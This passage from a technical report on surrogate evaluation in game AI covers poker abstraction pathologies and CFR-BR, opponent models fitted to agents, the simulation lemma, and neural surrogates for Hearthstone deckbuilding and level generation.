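| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the surrogate contains only row B and column c. The row player wins 5, and B guarantees at least 5 in the full game. If the surrogate also contains row A, the solver switches to A because it yields 8 against c. But A yields nothing if a real opponent chooses d.

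Giving the opponent more options in the surrogate can also produce a strategy that does worse in the full game. If the surrogate has both rows but only columns a and b, any mix that plays row B at least 62.5% of the time guarantees 7 in the surrogate and at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding column c leaves only one solution, which plays row B 54.5% of the time and guarantees only 3.27 in the full game.

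An abstract game can also have many equilibria, and the surrogate gives no basis for choosing among them. In one Leduc abstraction, the solver returned a strategy with an exploitability of 345.7, while the best equilibrium of the same abstract game had 232.9. Always choosing the best equilibrium would not remove the pathologies. When the abstraction kept all three cards separate for both players, even the best equilibrium had an exploitability of 357.7. In *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, Waugh found that larger abstractions can also be worse by a second measure, based on how many mistakes a strategy makes.

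Waugh and colleagues proved that refining the agent's abstraction cannot make its solution more exploitable if the opponent in the abstract game is unabstracted, as in the right-hand column of the Leduc table. The solution is then the strategy with the best worst case among all those that the agent's groups allow, and finer groups allow all the old strategies and some new ones. The opponent's abstraction can matter more than the agent's own. An agent that could not see its private card until the public card arrived had an exploitability of 219.3 after training against an unabstracted opponent. An unabstracted agent had an exploitability of 491.0 after training against an opponent that used the finest of the three groupings.

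Waugh and colleagues expected such pathologies to also be common in larger poker games. Two years later, Johanson and colleagues used the faster calculation to check this in limit hold'em and did not find them to be common. With each of four abstraction methods, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies, though with diminishing returns. Two of the comparisons were strict refinements, in which every fine bucket lies inside one coarse bucket. The toy game proves that a finer surrogate can be worse, but this seems to be rare in hold'em with the usual methods and sizes.

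### Overfitting to the abstract game

When Johanson and colleagues kept the abstraction fixed and ran CFR for longer, exploitability in the abstract game kept falling, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. They described this as a form of overfitting.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports figures for the two abstractions described above. With 10 buckets, real exploitability fell to a low of 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then rose to 305. With 9,000 buckets, it fell to 241 within the first hour, then rose to 289. Further iterations add optimisation pressure by adapting the strategy more closely to an opponent who cannot distinguish the hands within a bucket. Some of these adaptations presumably lose money against an opponent who can.

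### Training against an unabstracted opponent

The safe case in Leduc suggests leaving the opponent unabstracted as a remedy. In limit hold'em, ordinary CFR would need about 140 terabytes of memory to store such an opponent. Johanson, Bard and colleagues introduced CFR-BR, which needs about one gigabyte for the opponent.

The agent still uses buckets and learns by CFR. Its opponent doesn't use buckets and plays a *best response*, the strategy that wins the most against the agent's current one. A best response has no regret by definition, so the argument that CFR approaches an equilibrium still holds. To save time and memory, each iteration draws one set of public cards for the second and third rounds. During the first two rounds, the opponent learns by CFR without abstraction. From the third round on, the program computes an exact best response for the cards drawn, uses it to update the agent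 and discards it.

Johanson and colleagues first checked the method on a shortened version of hold'em, small enough for CFR to handle an unabstracted opponent directly. With one abstraction, ordinary CFR produced a strategy with an exploitability of 144 mbb/g, while training against the unabstracted opponent gave 81. With another, the figures were 103 and 25. CFR-BR reached the same improved values in both cases. The table gives the results for full limit hold'em:

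| Exploitability in mbb/g | 10 buckets | 9,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| CFR at its lowest point | 277 | 241 |
| CFR at the end of the run | 305.0 | 289.3 |
| CFR-BR | 92.6 | 60.7 |
| Saved by stopping CFR at its lowest point | 28 | 48 |
| Saved by CFR-BR | 212.4 | 228.6 |

Stopping CFR when its exploitability was lowest would remove 9% of the final exploitability with 10 buckets and 17% with 9,000, while CFR-BR removes 70% and 79%. Finding that point also requires real evaluations under any of the general stopping rules discussed later. One exact exploitability calculation took 76 processor-days in 2011, about fifty times as long as CFR needed to reach its lowest point with 10 buckets. However, CFR-BR's average strategy converged more slowly than CFR's when both methods solved the shortened game without abstraction.

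The difference is so large because early stopping can only choose among the strategies that CFR passes through on its way to the abstract equilibrium. With 10 buckets, the final CFR strategy has a surrogate score of about 0 and a real score of −305, so its selection gap is 305. The best strategy that the buckets allow has a real score of about −93. The identity from the first section splits the gap into two parts. About 93, less than a third, is the difference between the surrogate score and the best available real score, and it comes from the coarse buckets. The other 212 is regret.

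With only two buckets, CFR-BR produced a strategy with an exploitability of 218 mbb/g, compared with 305 for CFR with 10 buckets. The two-bucket game has about 96,000 information sets, roughly one six-hundredth as many as the 10-bucket game. Johanson and colleagues also applied CFR-BR to a much larger abstraction, with 5.8 billion information sets, which was used by Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's program for the 2011 competition. Exploitability fell from 104 to 41 mbb/g.

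### Worst case or match results

The CFR-BR strategies were much less exploitable, but they lost to the CFR strategies from the same abstractions, by 24 to 26 mbb/g with 10 buckets and by 17 to 19 with 9,000 (margin of error 1.2). An equilibrium of the abstract game cannot lose on average to another strategy from the same abstraction, so CFR-BR could at best have drawn with 10 buckets. CFR-BR optimizes against an opponent who sees everything and knows the agent's strategy, which loses money against an opponent without those advantages. The CFR strategies also lost less than the CFR-BR strategies against Hyperborean, whose abstraction was 100 times larger.

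The 2010 competition shows a similar mismatch. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven entrants and compared it with their results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked agent:

| Agent | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
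| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Five of these agents, counting Rockhopper itself, are within 9 mbb/g of one another in the match results, but their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399 mbb/g. The rank correlation between the two columns, with low exploitability counted as good, is 0.71. That is fairly high, but someone who chose the match leader for safety would have got a strategy that could lose 300 mbb/g, more than twice as much as the safest one. PULPO, the second most exploitable, won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings against all entrants. Its programmer had deliberately given up safety to win more from weak opponents.

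Variance-reduced scoring can lessen the effect of luck on match results, but match results and exploitability would disagree even if both were measured perfectly. Exploitability limits how much an agent can expect to lose to an opponent who knows its whole strategy. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without that knowledge could win even 135 mbb/g from the safest agent. For a program that will play a fixed group of imperfect opponents, tournament winnings may be the better real evaluation. A surrogate can therefore diverge widely from one standard and only slightly from the other, so a developer has to choose the standard before measuring the gap.

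*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) shows how head-to-head results and exploitability can each mislead on their own. In Leduc hold'em, a near-equilibrium strategy beat an agent trained by reinforcement learning by 0.72 chips per game. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.4, slightly more than a best response to random play wins. Exploitability is the same for a strong chess program that loses to one clever line and a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time.

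Some games are too large to compute an exact best response, so researchers also need a surrogate for a strategy's worst-case performance. Poker researchers have used *local best response*, a shallow search with a hand-written estimate of each position's value. Timbers and colleagues instead trained a neural network opponent that also uses search. Both methods find only a lower bound on exploitability. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, local best response found 65% of a random player's exploitability, and the trained opponent found 99%. Against a player that always calls, local best response found 99% and the trained opponent found 69%. Timbers and colleagues also noticed that local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet, a pathology like those in Leduc.

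### Wrong payoffs that gave a better strategy

In 2008 the University of Alberta's program Polaris played a match against human professionals. Some of its strategies came from abstract games with altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for every win. The changes were meant to make the program play more aggressively, which might win more from weak opponents, but they were also expected to make the strategies more exploitable. When Johanson and colleagues calculated exploitability in the unaltered game, it was slightly lower. The strategy with the 7% bonus had an exploitability of 227.5 mbb/g, compared with 235.3 for the strategy from the same abstraction with correct payoffs.

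They then varied the bonus from −25% to +25% in another abstraction. Correct payoffs gave 267.2 mbb/g and a 4% bonus gave 261.2, where lower is better. They suggested that the altered payoffs may cover up some of the errors the abstraction causes, but left this for further study. As with the Doom surrogate at temperature 1.15, making the rules less accurate gave a better agent. The improvement was about 2%, which is tiny compared with the effect of an unabstracted opponent.

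### Since the solution of limit hold'em

Since January 2015, solving two-player limit hold'em has not required a simplified game. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) describes how Johanson and three colleagues solved the full game in a computation that ran for three months. They used CFR+, a variant of CFR that one of them, Oskari Tammelin, had invented, and compressed the data to save memory. They did not merge strategically different hands, so there was no error from abstraction. Researchers still simplify games as large as no-limit hold'em, which has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points.

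Recent work has focused on better ways to form the groups. *KrwEmd* (2025) and *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) both criticise groupings that forget everything about earlier rounds and report better results from keeping some of that history. *KrwEmd* compares the two approaches at an equal number of groups, so its result is compatible with the good result for the forgetful 9,000-bucket abstraction, where forgetting made room for many more buckets.

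Li and Huang (2026) use the real game to design the surrogate in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*. They run a few iterations of CFR on an unabstracted endgame, record what each hand is worth at every decision point, and group hands with similar values. After ten iterations, far too few to find a good strategy, the ranking of hands by value already has a rank correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000. In ordinary hold'em endgames with 200 groups, this method gave 24% less exploitability than grouping hands by their chance of winning when the initial CFR run lasted 500 iterations, but the result was 7% worse with ten. The benefit is greater where hands have no single order of strength. In a variant with two sets of public cards and a split pot, 50 groups based on a single ranking gave an exploitability of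 5.6% of the pot, compared with 0.2% for the new method.

A language model can also design the groups. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) described the game to GPT-5.5 and asked it to propose features of a hand, such as how easily a later card could make it a loser, and to score every hand on them. A clustering program then grouped the hands by their scores. In two hold'em endgames, strategies solved with 20 of these groups were 28% more exploitable than strategies solved with 20 groups based on expected hand strength, but with 100 groups they were 62% less exploitable. A poker-specific method that also considers how the last card may change a hand's strength was clearly better at 50 groups, the only size at which the paper reports this comparison. When two weaker language models designed the groups, the results were worse than with groups based on hand strength at both 50 and 100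 groups.

*Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) treats moves like words and groups those that occur in similar contexts in records of play. The method needs no game-specific knowledge, but it does not outperform abstraction methods designed for a particular game.

Both methods by Li and Huang solve the abstract game with the groups applied to both players, so the exploitability they report depends on both the grouping and which strategy the solver finds within it. CFR-BR removes the second effect by finding the least exploitable strategy that a grouping allows. Johanson and colleagues used it to compare three abstractions of limit hold'em that each had 10 buckets but used different measures of hand strength, and exploitability ranged from 87 to 107 mbb/g. With ordinary CFR, a difference of that size could come entirely from which equilibrium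 the solver found.

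## An agent trained against fitted models of its opponents

A surrogate can keep the real rules of a game and replace only the other players. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained an agent against neural networks that imitated its opponents. The networks were almost exact, with errors of at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the agent's payoff per interaction was about 1.0 higher against the networks than against the real opponents, where it averaged 2.8 at the end of training.

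### The game and the opponents

Three agents meet in pairs. In each interaction, one agent, the donor, chooses a gift $a$ between 0 and 1. The donor loses $a$ and the recipient gains $10a$. The recipient then gives the donor a public rating between 0 and 1, and an agent's reputation is the average of its ratings so far. If everyone always gave the maximum gift, each agent would lose 1 in half of its interactions and gain 10 in the other half, averaging 4.5 per interaction. An episode lasts about 50 interactions.

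The two opponents follow a fixed rule called Stern Judging, which comes from research on how reputation sustains cooperation. They give only to recipients with a good reputation, and they rate donors as follows:

| Recipient's reputation | Donor gives | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good rating | Bad rating |
| Bad | Bad rating | Good rating |

The experiment uses a smooth version, in which gifts and ratings vary continuously between the extremes. Giving to an agent with a bad reputation damages the donor's own reputation, so the learner has to make its gift depend on who receives it. The learner only learns how much to give, and its rating of a donor always equals the gift it received.

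### Fitting the opponents

The learner improves by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting its policy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. To find that direction, it has to calculate how a slightly larger gift would change the recipient's rating, how that rating would change later gifts, and so on through the group. It cannot do this when its opponents' rules are hidden, so it fits two networks to each opponent, one for gifts and one for ratings, and uses them to calculate these effects.

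In the main version of the experiment, the learner first played 100 episodes with random gifts and recorded what the opponents did. It fitted the networks to these records and froze their weights. In each of 400 training rounds, it played real episodes, replayed the same sequence of pairings with the networks in place of the opponents, and adjusted its policy to raise the simulated payoff.

| Training method | Runs in which the gift came to depend on reputation | Real payoff per interaction |
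|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the opponents' rules | 5 of 5 | 3.25 |
| Networks refitted on recent games | 1 of 3 | 2.56 ± 0.32 |
| The same, with noise added to the learner's gifts | 0 of 3 | 2.71 ± 0.20 |
| Networks fitted to random play, then frozen | 7 of 10 | 2.81 ± 0.42 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over runs. Refitting works poorly because the agent's own games cluster around mutual cooperation and contain little information about how the opponents behave elsewhere. The seven successful runs with frozen networks averaged 3.06, or 94% of the payoff with direct access. In the other three, the agent ended up giving everyone the same gift and earned about 2.22.

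### Where the gap of 1.0 could come from

The gap was about 1.0 when the networks were frozen, but only 0.1 to 0.3 when the learner refitted them during training. The gap was present before the first policy update and did not grow, so the learner did not create it by exploiting the surrogate, unlike the Doom agent that made fireballs vanish. Refitting seems to be the worse method despite its smaller gap, as with the Doom temperatures, although three runs are too few to be sure.

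Lin and colleagues tested the frozen networks on a grid of 32 × 32 points that covered the full range of their two inputs. The mean error was about zero and the largest was 0.012, so the low mean did not hide large errors in rare situations. An error of 0.012 in an opponent's gift is worth 0.12 to the learner when it receives. The learner receives only half the time, so this comes to 0.06 per interaction, and the gap is about 17 times that.

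Lin and colleagues suggest that small errors compound. If a network rates the learner slightly too highly, the learner's simulated reputation rises and it receives a larger gift. Under Stern Judging, a gift to an agent in good standing also improves the giver's reputation, which affects the next interaction. Errors that cancel over the whole grid might all be overestimates in the situations that occur in play.

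They say only that the data are consistent with this explanation, and parts of it fit the results poorly. The upward errors are supposed to occur at the boundary between giving and refusing, where the trained policy spends its time, but the gap was just as large when the policy was untrained. They also argue that the gap stays bounded because each step passes on at most a quarter of an error. At that rate, repeated errors of 0.012 along a single chain would never add up to more than 0.016. A mismatch elsewhere in the simulation, for instance in the starting reputations, could also produce a constant gap. Running the simulation with the opponents' true rules in place of the networks would test this, since any remaining gap could not come from the networks.

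Lin and colleagues left the gap in place. They use the surrogate payoff only to monitor training and base their performance claims on payoffs against the real opponents.

### The simulation lemma

The effect of a model's errors on an agent's score can be written down exactly. Suppose that the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of the next state $s'$ depends only on the current state $s$ and the agent's action $a$. The model uses $\hat P$ instead, with the same rewards. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its value, where the discount $\gamma$ is below 1. If $V^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real game and $\hat V^\pi$ is its total in the model, then

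$$\hat V^\pi - V^\pi = \gamma \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} \big[\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, \hat V^\pi(s').$$

The left-hand side is the gap. On the right, $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the real game. An error counts in proportion to these visits, and it matters more if the wrong next state is worth much more or less than the right one.

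The on-policy error is an average weighted by $d^\pi$, not by the test set, so it changes whenever the policy changes. If a model is exact in 99% of test situations and completely wrong in the other 1%, its average test error is low, but an agent that spends all its time in that 1% faces a hundred times the average. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that an agent can learn to visit a single badly modelled transition repeatedly.

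The simulation lemma, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, turns the formula into a guarantee. It assumes that the model and the game have the same states, actions and rewards, that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that for every state and action the absolute differences between $\hat P$ and $P$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$. In its usual discounted form, it then gives for every policy

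$$\big|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi\big| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A total difference of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means the model moves at most 0.005 of the probability from some next states to others. Moving it from a state worth 0 to a state worth 100 changes the expected return by 0.5. This can happen over a discounted total of 99 steps, so the model's return can be too high by up to 99 × 0.5 = 49.5. An agent that scores 80 in the model is therefore guaranteed only 30.5 in the real game.

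In some games, the error in the predicted return comes fairly close to the bound. Suppose the agent is stuck in a room where it gets no reward, and the model wrongly predicts a 0.5% chance per step of escaping to a place where it gets a reward of 1 on every step forever. The real return is 0, but the return under the model is 33.1.

In most games, the gap is much smaller than the bound. The bound allows for an error of the full 0.01 in every state the agent reaches, always in the same direction and always between a worthless state and a perfect one. If the values of the wrong and right next states never differ by more than 2 points, the same calculation gives a gap of at most 0.99. A developer who doesn't know that the values are this close, and wants the lemma to guarantee a gap of at most 1, needs an error of about 0.0002 in every state. If the error comes from limited data and is inversely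 proportional to the square root of the sample size, this takes roughly 2,500 times as much data as an error of 0.01.

The on-policy error can replace $\varepsilon$ in the bound and often makes it tighter, but measuring that error requires real games with the finished agent. A shorter horizon also tightens the bound, which is one reason to keep imagined episodes short. With a discount of 14/15 (a horizon of about 15 steps), an error of 0.01 allows a gap of 1.05 out of a maximum of 15, or 7% instead of almost half.

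The lemma does not help with the reciprocity experiment, because the opponents' gifts are exact numbers rather than random draws. If an opponent gives 0.50, the total difference is 2, the largest possible, whether the network predicts 0.51 or 0.90, since either prediction puts all the probability on the wrong outcome. For continuous states, Dann and colleagues recommend measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

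### Training the model where policies will go

Developers usually fit a model by making its predictions as accurate as possible on average over the recorded data. Dann and colleagues propose to minimise the largest gap that any policy could produce:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|,$$

where $M$ is the real game and $\hat M$ the model. By this standard, a model may ignore anything that does not affect returns, such as static on a television in the background. Matching only the best achievable return would be too weak a standard, because the model could then misjudge every other course of action.

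Dann and colleagues treat the problem as a contest between the model and an adversary. In each round, the adversary picks a policy and the developer updates the model, which incurs a penalty for bad predictions in the situations that this policy visits in the real game. They prove that the average gap on the adversary's policies shrinks towards zero if the difference between the model's total penalty and that of the best fixed model in hindsight grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The result requires that one of the candidate models fits the game.

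The adversary is a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for reaching situations where the model predicts badly, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find these situations and the developer can collect data there. On continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and agents trained only in the model came close to the best possible performance in the real task. However, the method requires running the adversary's policies in the real game.

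The reciprocity experiment suggests why an adversary should choose the data. Networks refitted to the agent's recent games had a small gap, but they modeled the alternatives so poorly that the agent rarely learned the better policy.

### Four tests for fitted agents

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, fitted surrogates to agents controlled by the language model GPT-5.4 mini. In their simulation, 17 agents move around a circle. At each step, every agent reads a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chooses to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the language model, and the surrogate replaces these with predicted probabilities for the three actions.

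The language model reacted differently depending on how the text described the same positions, so each of three descriptions got its own surrogate. One description summarised the positions in six numbers. The other two listed the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, labelled either by the section's centre or by its boundaries. Ezaki and colleagues tested the surrogates at four levels and stopped work on a surrogate when it failed one:

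| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeatability | Do predictions hold for a second batch of responses to the same situations? | All three continued |
| 2. Held-out prediction | Can the surrogate predict responses to designed situations left out of training? | All three passed |
| 3. Coverage | Do the training data contain situations like those that a running group creates, with consistent responses? | Only the six-number surrogate passed |
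| 4. New group runs | Does the frozen surrogate, generating its own runs, match new runs of the language model? | Partly |

The training data for the surrogate for sections labelled by their boundaries contained an exact match for every situation from the group runs, so a rule based on distance from the data, like the distance penalties discussed later, would have accepted them all. But among 1,430 situations with 16 other agents, only 5.3% had adequate support. In 64.4%, the language model's responses to the most similar training situations disagreed too much. In another 30.3%, agents mostly moved in the similar training situations but tended to stay in the group runs.

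The first version of the six-number surrogate did well on designed situations, but in group runs it predicted a 4% to 24% chance of staying in cases where the language model always moved. Ezaki and colleagues added a rule to separate these cases from balanced arrangements, in which agents do stay, and compared both versions with 44 new group runs. The revised version's error was 0.057 lower on average for the share of agents that moved and 0.013 lower for the group's final alignment, measured from 0 to 1. It did not improve on every measure in every condition.

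By these standards, the opponent networks in the reciprocity experiment did extremely well at level 2, and their grid left no large region of inputs unchecked. They still missed the real payoff by 1.0 when they generated whole episodes, a kind of error that only level 4 can reveal. Level 4 also has a limit. Ezaki and colleagues did not train any new agent against their surrogates, and a newly optimised agent would lead the group into other situations, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with that agent taking part.

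## Hearthstone decks ranked by a neural network

A developer can also build that comparison into the search by regularly running promising candidates through the real evaluation and adding the results to the surrogate's training data. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021) did this for the online card game Hearthstone in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*. Their optimiser changed only the deck, not the program that played it.

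Each Hearthstone player starts with 30 health points and a deck of 30 cards, and tries to reduce the other's health to zero. Zhang and colleagues searched for decks for one character class, the Rogue, choosing from 180 cards with at most two copies of each. To test a deck, they played 200 games against six fixed opponent decks in SabberStone, a simulator built by the game's community. The deck's score was the average difference in health between the two players at the end of a game. This score can range from −30 to 30 and changes more smoothly than the win rate.

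### One deck for every style of play

The optimiser, MAP-Elites, searches for many different kinds of good solutions instead of a single best one. It sorts decks into a grid by two measures of playing style, the average numbers of turns in a game and cards in hand. Each cell holds one deck, its *elite*.

1. Generate 100 random decks and put each into its cell.
2. Take an existing elite and replace some of its cards with random ones.
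3. Score the new deck and measure its playing style.
4. Keep it if its cell is empty or if it beats the elite there. Then return to step 2.

The finished grid, or *archive*, might have a deck that wins quickly in one corner and a deck that drags games out in another.

Without a surrogate, step 3 takes 200 games every time. Zhang and colleagues' method, DSA-ME, uses two loops. In the inner loop, a small neural network predicts a deck's score, game length and hand size from the number of copies of each card it contains. MAP-Elites runs for a million iterations on these predictions alone. In the outer loop, every elite from the inner archive plays 200 simulated games. The results determine whether it enters a second, permanent archive, and they are added to the training data. The network then trains again, and the inner loop starts over with an empty archive. Starting over helps because each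 inner archive leaves different cells of the permanent one unfilled. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same inner archive throughout, the search filled fewer cells.

### Retrained and frozen models

Each search could test 10,000 decks, or two million simulated games. The table shows averages over five runs, and the last column is the sum of the scores of all elites in the permanent archive.

| Surrogate | Best score | Best win rate | Cells filled | Total score |
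|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 90.6% | 14.4% | 137 |
| Neural network, trained once on random decks | 18.7 | 97.1% | 21.6% | 195 |
| Linear model, retrained during the search | 20.1 | 96.2% | 27.9% | 276 |
| Neural network, retrained during the search (DSA-ME) | 22.3 | 98.4% | 31.9% | 339 |

A linear model gives each card a fixed value, whatever else is in the deck, so it cannot represent cards that are only good together. The linear model still filled more cells than the neural network that was trained only once, because it kept learning from the decks that the search found. That network had learned from 10,000 random decks, apparently in addition to the 10,000 that its search could test.

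Freezing the network isn't harmful in itself. Zhang and colleagues also froze a network that had been through a complete DSA-ME run and used it in a new search, which did better than DSA-ME. A network trained from scratch on the data from such a run did about equally well, so the advantage came from the decks in the training data and not from the gradual retraining. (It isn't a cheaper method, since someone has to pay for the earlier run.)

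The differences in best win rate between the three surrogates are not statistically significant. Each elite's score also comes from the same 200 games used to select it for its cell, so the optimizer's curse inflates the scores in every row.

### Why accuracy on random decks says little

If a program draws 30 cards at random from two copies each of 180 cards, a particular combination of five different cards appears in fewer than one deck in 10,000. A training set of 10,000 random decks therefore contains that combination less than once on average, too rarely for the network to learn how strong it is. The network's average error on other random decks can still be small, because hardly any of them contain the combination either. MAP-Elites, however, builds on its best decks over a million iterations and can easily assemble combinations that random drawing almost never produces. The network's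 predictions for these combinations are unreliable, and the search keeps the decks whose strength the network overestimates.

Suppose a certain kind of card helps most random decks a little. The network may learn that more of these cards are always better, and the inner loop then fills decks with them. If these decks lose their simulated games, the training data then include decks that the network overrated, which steers the next search toward other decks. The optimiser thus has the same role as the adversary in Dann and colleagues' method, which searches for situations where the model predicts badly.

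Errors are harder to correct when the network underrates a deck, because the inner loop usually discards the deck and the simulator never tests it. MAP-Elites reduces this problem because even a deck with a low prediction gets tested if its cell contains nothing better. The variety of cells is also part of the reason retraining worked here but not in the reciprocity experiment, where the learner's recent games were too similar.

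Zhang and colleagues tested the final network on decks from a separate DSA-ME run, a much more relevant test than random decks. The root-mean-square error was about 0.7 turns for game length, 0.3 cards for hand size and 3.8 points for the health difference. The mean squared error for the health difference was 14.7, and luck in the 200 games can explain less than a third of it. A single game's health difference lies between −30 and 30, so its variance is at most 900 and the variance of a 200-game average is at most 4.5.

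They then ran a new inner search on this network and tested all the elites it produced in simulated games. After testing, 44% of the elites still held a cell in the archive, while the others had landed in the same cell as a better deck. Only 3% were in exactly the cell the network had predicted, but the true cell was on average 2.45 steps away on the grid. The network could guide the search to the right region, but simulated games were still needed to determine which decks to keep.

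### Predicting more than the result

MAP-Elites needs the game length and hand size to find a deck's cell, so the inner loop could not have used a network that predicted only the score. Zhang and colleagues also had the network predict nine more quantities, including the damage dealt and the number of cards drawn, hoping it would learn more about how decks work. The total score fell from 339 to 313 with retraining and from 195 to 169 without it. They suspect that the input was too simple, because it contains only the number of copies of each card, not the cards' mana costs or effects. Some of the extra quantities, such as the number of minion cards, are also just sums over the deck list.

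Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues had more success with an intermediate prediction in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022). Their method, DSAGE, keeps the playing agent fixed and searches for mazes and Super Mario levels that lead it to behave differently. One network predicts a map of how often the agent will visit each tile. A second network takes the level and this map and predicts the result and the measures for the grid.

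In the mazes, the map of visits reduced the average error in the predicted path length from 151.5 to 96.6 steps, out of a maximum of 648. The path length is proportional to the sum of the visits, so it can be estimated closely from an accurate map. The map did not improve predictions of how often Mario jumps (the error was 6.5 without it and 7.2 with it), because it does not record the order of the visits. Even so, the archive's total score was higher with the map in both games.

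Frequent correction also had a large effect. DSA-ME tests every elite of the inner archive, so the maze budget allowed only six or seven rounds of retraining. DSAGE tests one level from each block of neighbouring cells and completed about 220 rounds. To check whether the extra training time explained the improvement, Bhatt and colleagues gave a version with few rounds the same total amount of training as DSAGE. Its total score in the mazes rose from 14,568 to 14,936, well below DSAGE's 16,447. In Mario it fell from 2,045 to 1,680, compared with 4,362 for DSAGE.

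In Mario, a version of the original method with few rounds and no map did worse than a search without a surrogate. It used 10,000 simulated evaluations to reach a total score that the search without a surrogate reached after 5,760 and DSAGE after 2,464. How often to run real evaluations therefore matters, and this report later gives rules for deciding, along with the other limits on the optimiser.

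DSAGE's predictions were far from exact. In the mazes, only 0.06% of the inner elites landed in the predicted cell, and their average distance from it was 53.8 steps on a grid of 256 by 162 cells. But an inner search made about 1.5 million predictions in around 90 seconds. Running 1.5 million real Mario evaluations one after another, at an average of 53 seconds each, would take two and a half years.

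### The simulator is a surrogate too

DSA-ME's permanent archive shows how well decks do when a program plays them in SabberStone. If the aim is to find out how good the decks are when people play them, the simulator is itself a surrogate, and the network is a surrogate for a surrogate. With $S$ for the network's prediction, $M$ for the simulator's score and $R$ for the score among human players, the gap has two parts:

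$$S - R = (S - M) + (M - R).$$

Retraining on simulator results can reduce $S - M$, but those results contain no information about $M - R$. The simulator would produce the same 200 games for a deck, and the network would learn the same prediction, whether people would win 60% or 40% of their games with it. A network that matched the simulator perfectly would still have all of the simulator's error, and the optimiser would favour decks that benefit from that error.

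Zhang and colleagues' playing program searches for the best sequence of moves up to the end of its turn and rates the resulting position with a small network. They trained the network with a single human-designed deck, which they chose because it requires long-term planning. They expected the program to handle other advanced Rogue decks, but a deck that needs a different plan may score badly only because the program misplays it. The six opponent decks also came from an earlier computer search, not from human tournaments. In *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019), de Mesentier Silva, Fontaine and colleagues used the same simulator with its standard player, which they called suboptimal but sufficient for their experiments. Decks evolved for a patient, controlling script did better than decks evolved for an aggressive one, but each script had its own decks, so the comparison does not separate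 the effect of the deck from the effect of the script.

Human opponents also change their decks. De Mesentier Silva and colleagues write a deck's overall win rate as

$$W_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,P(j),$$

where $W_{ij}$ is deck $i$'s win rate against deck $j$ and $P(j)$ is the share of opponents who play deck $j$. Suppose a deck wins 70% of its games against five opponents and 20% against a sixth. With equal shares it wins 62% overall, but if half of all players switch to the sixth deck, it wins only 45%. Strong decks with such a weakness exist in practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rated 58 Hearthstone decks from records of human games, and the top-rated one, Treant Druid, had a counter in the lower-rated Aggro Paladin.

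Programs and people can disagree widely about what is strong. *AlphaDefect* (2026) collects win rates for Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a player chooses a character and fights through a series of battles. The table compares people with two programs, one by Chen and Xie that plays without search and one called Spire Mentor that uses it:

| Character | People | Chen and Xie | Spire Mentor |
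|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 19.9% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Regent | 17.1% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Necrobinder | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Defect | 14.8% | 8.1% | 22.0% |

The rank correlation with the human results is 0 for Chen and Xie's program and −0.2 for Spire Mentor. Both correlations are based on only four characters, though, and the programs played earlier versions of the game than the people did.

Measuring $M - R$ takes human players, so the samples are usually small. In *It might be balanced, but is it actually good?* (2024), Rupp, Puddu and colleagues had people play levels before and after an optimiser balanced them for two identical scripted players. The 71 responses mostly showed that perceived balance improved, but some aspects seemed worse. Rupp and colleagues note that people adapt when they replay a level, while the scripts always follow the same strategy. In *RuleSmith* (2026), an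 optimiser balanced a game's rules by having language models play both sides. When four of its authors played 60 games, the two sides won 53.3% and 46.7%. That is encouraging, but the standard error is over six points, so the true figure for the side that won more could be anywhere from about 41% to 66%.

### Correcting the simulator from live games

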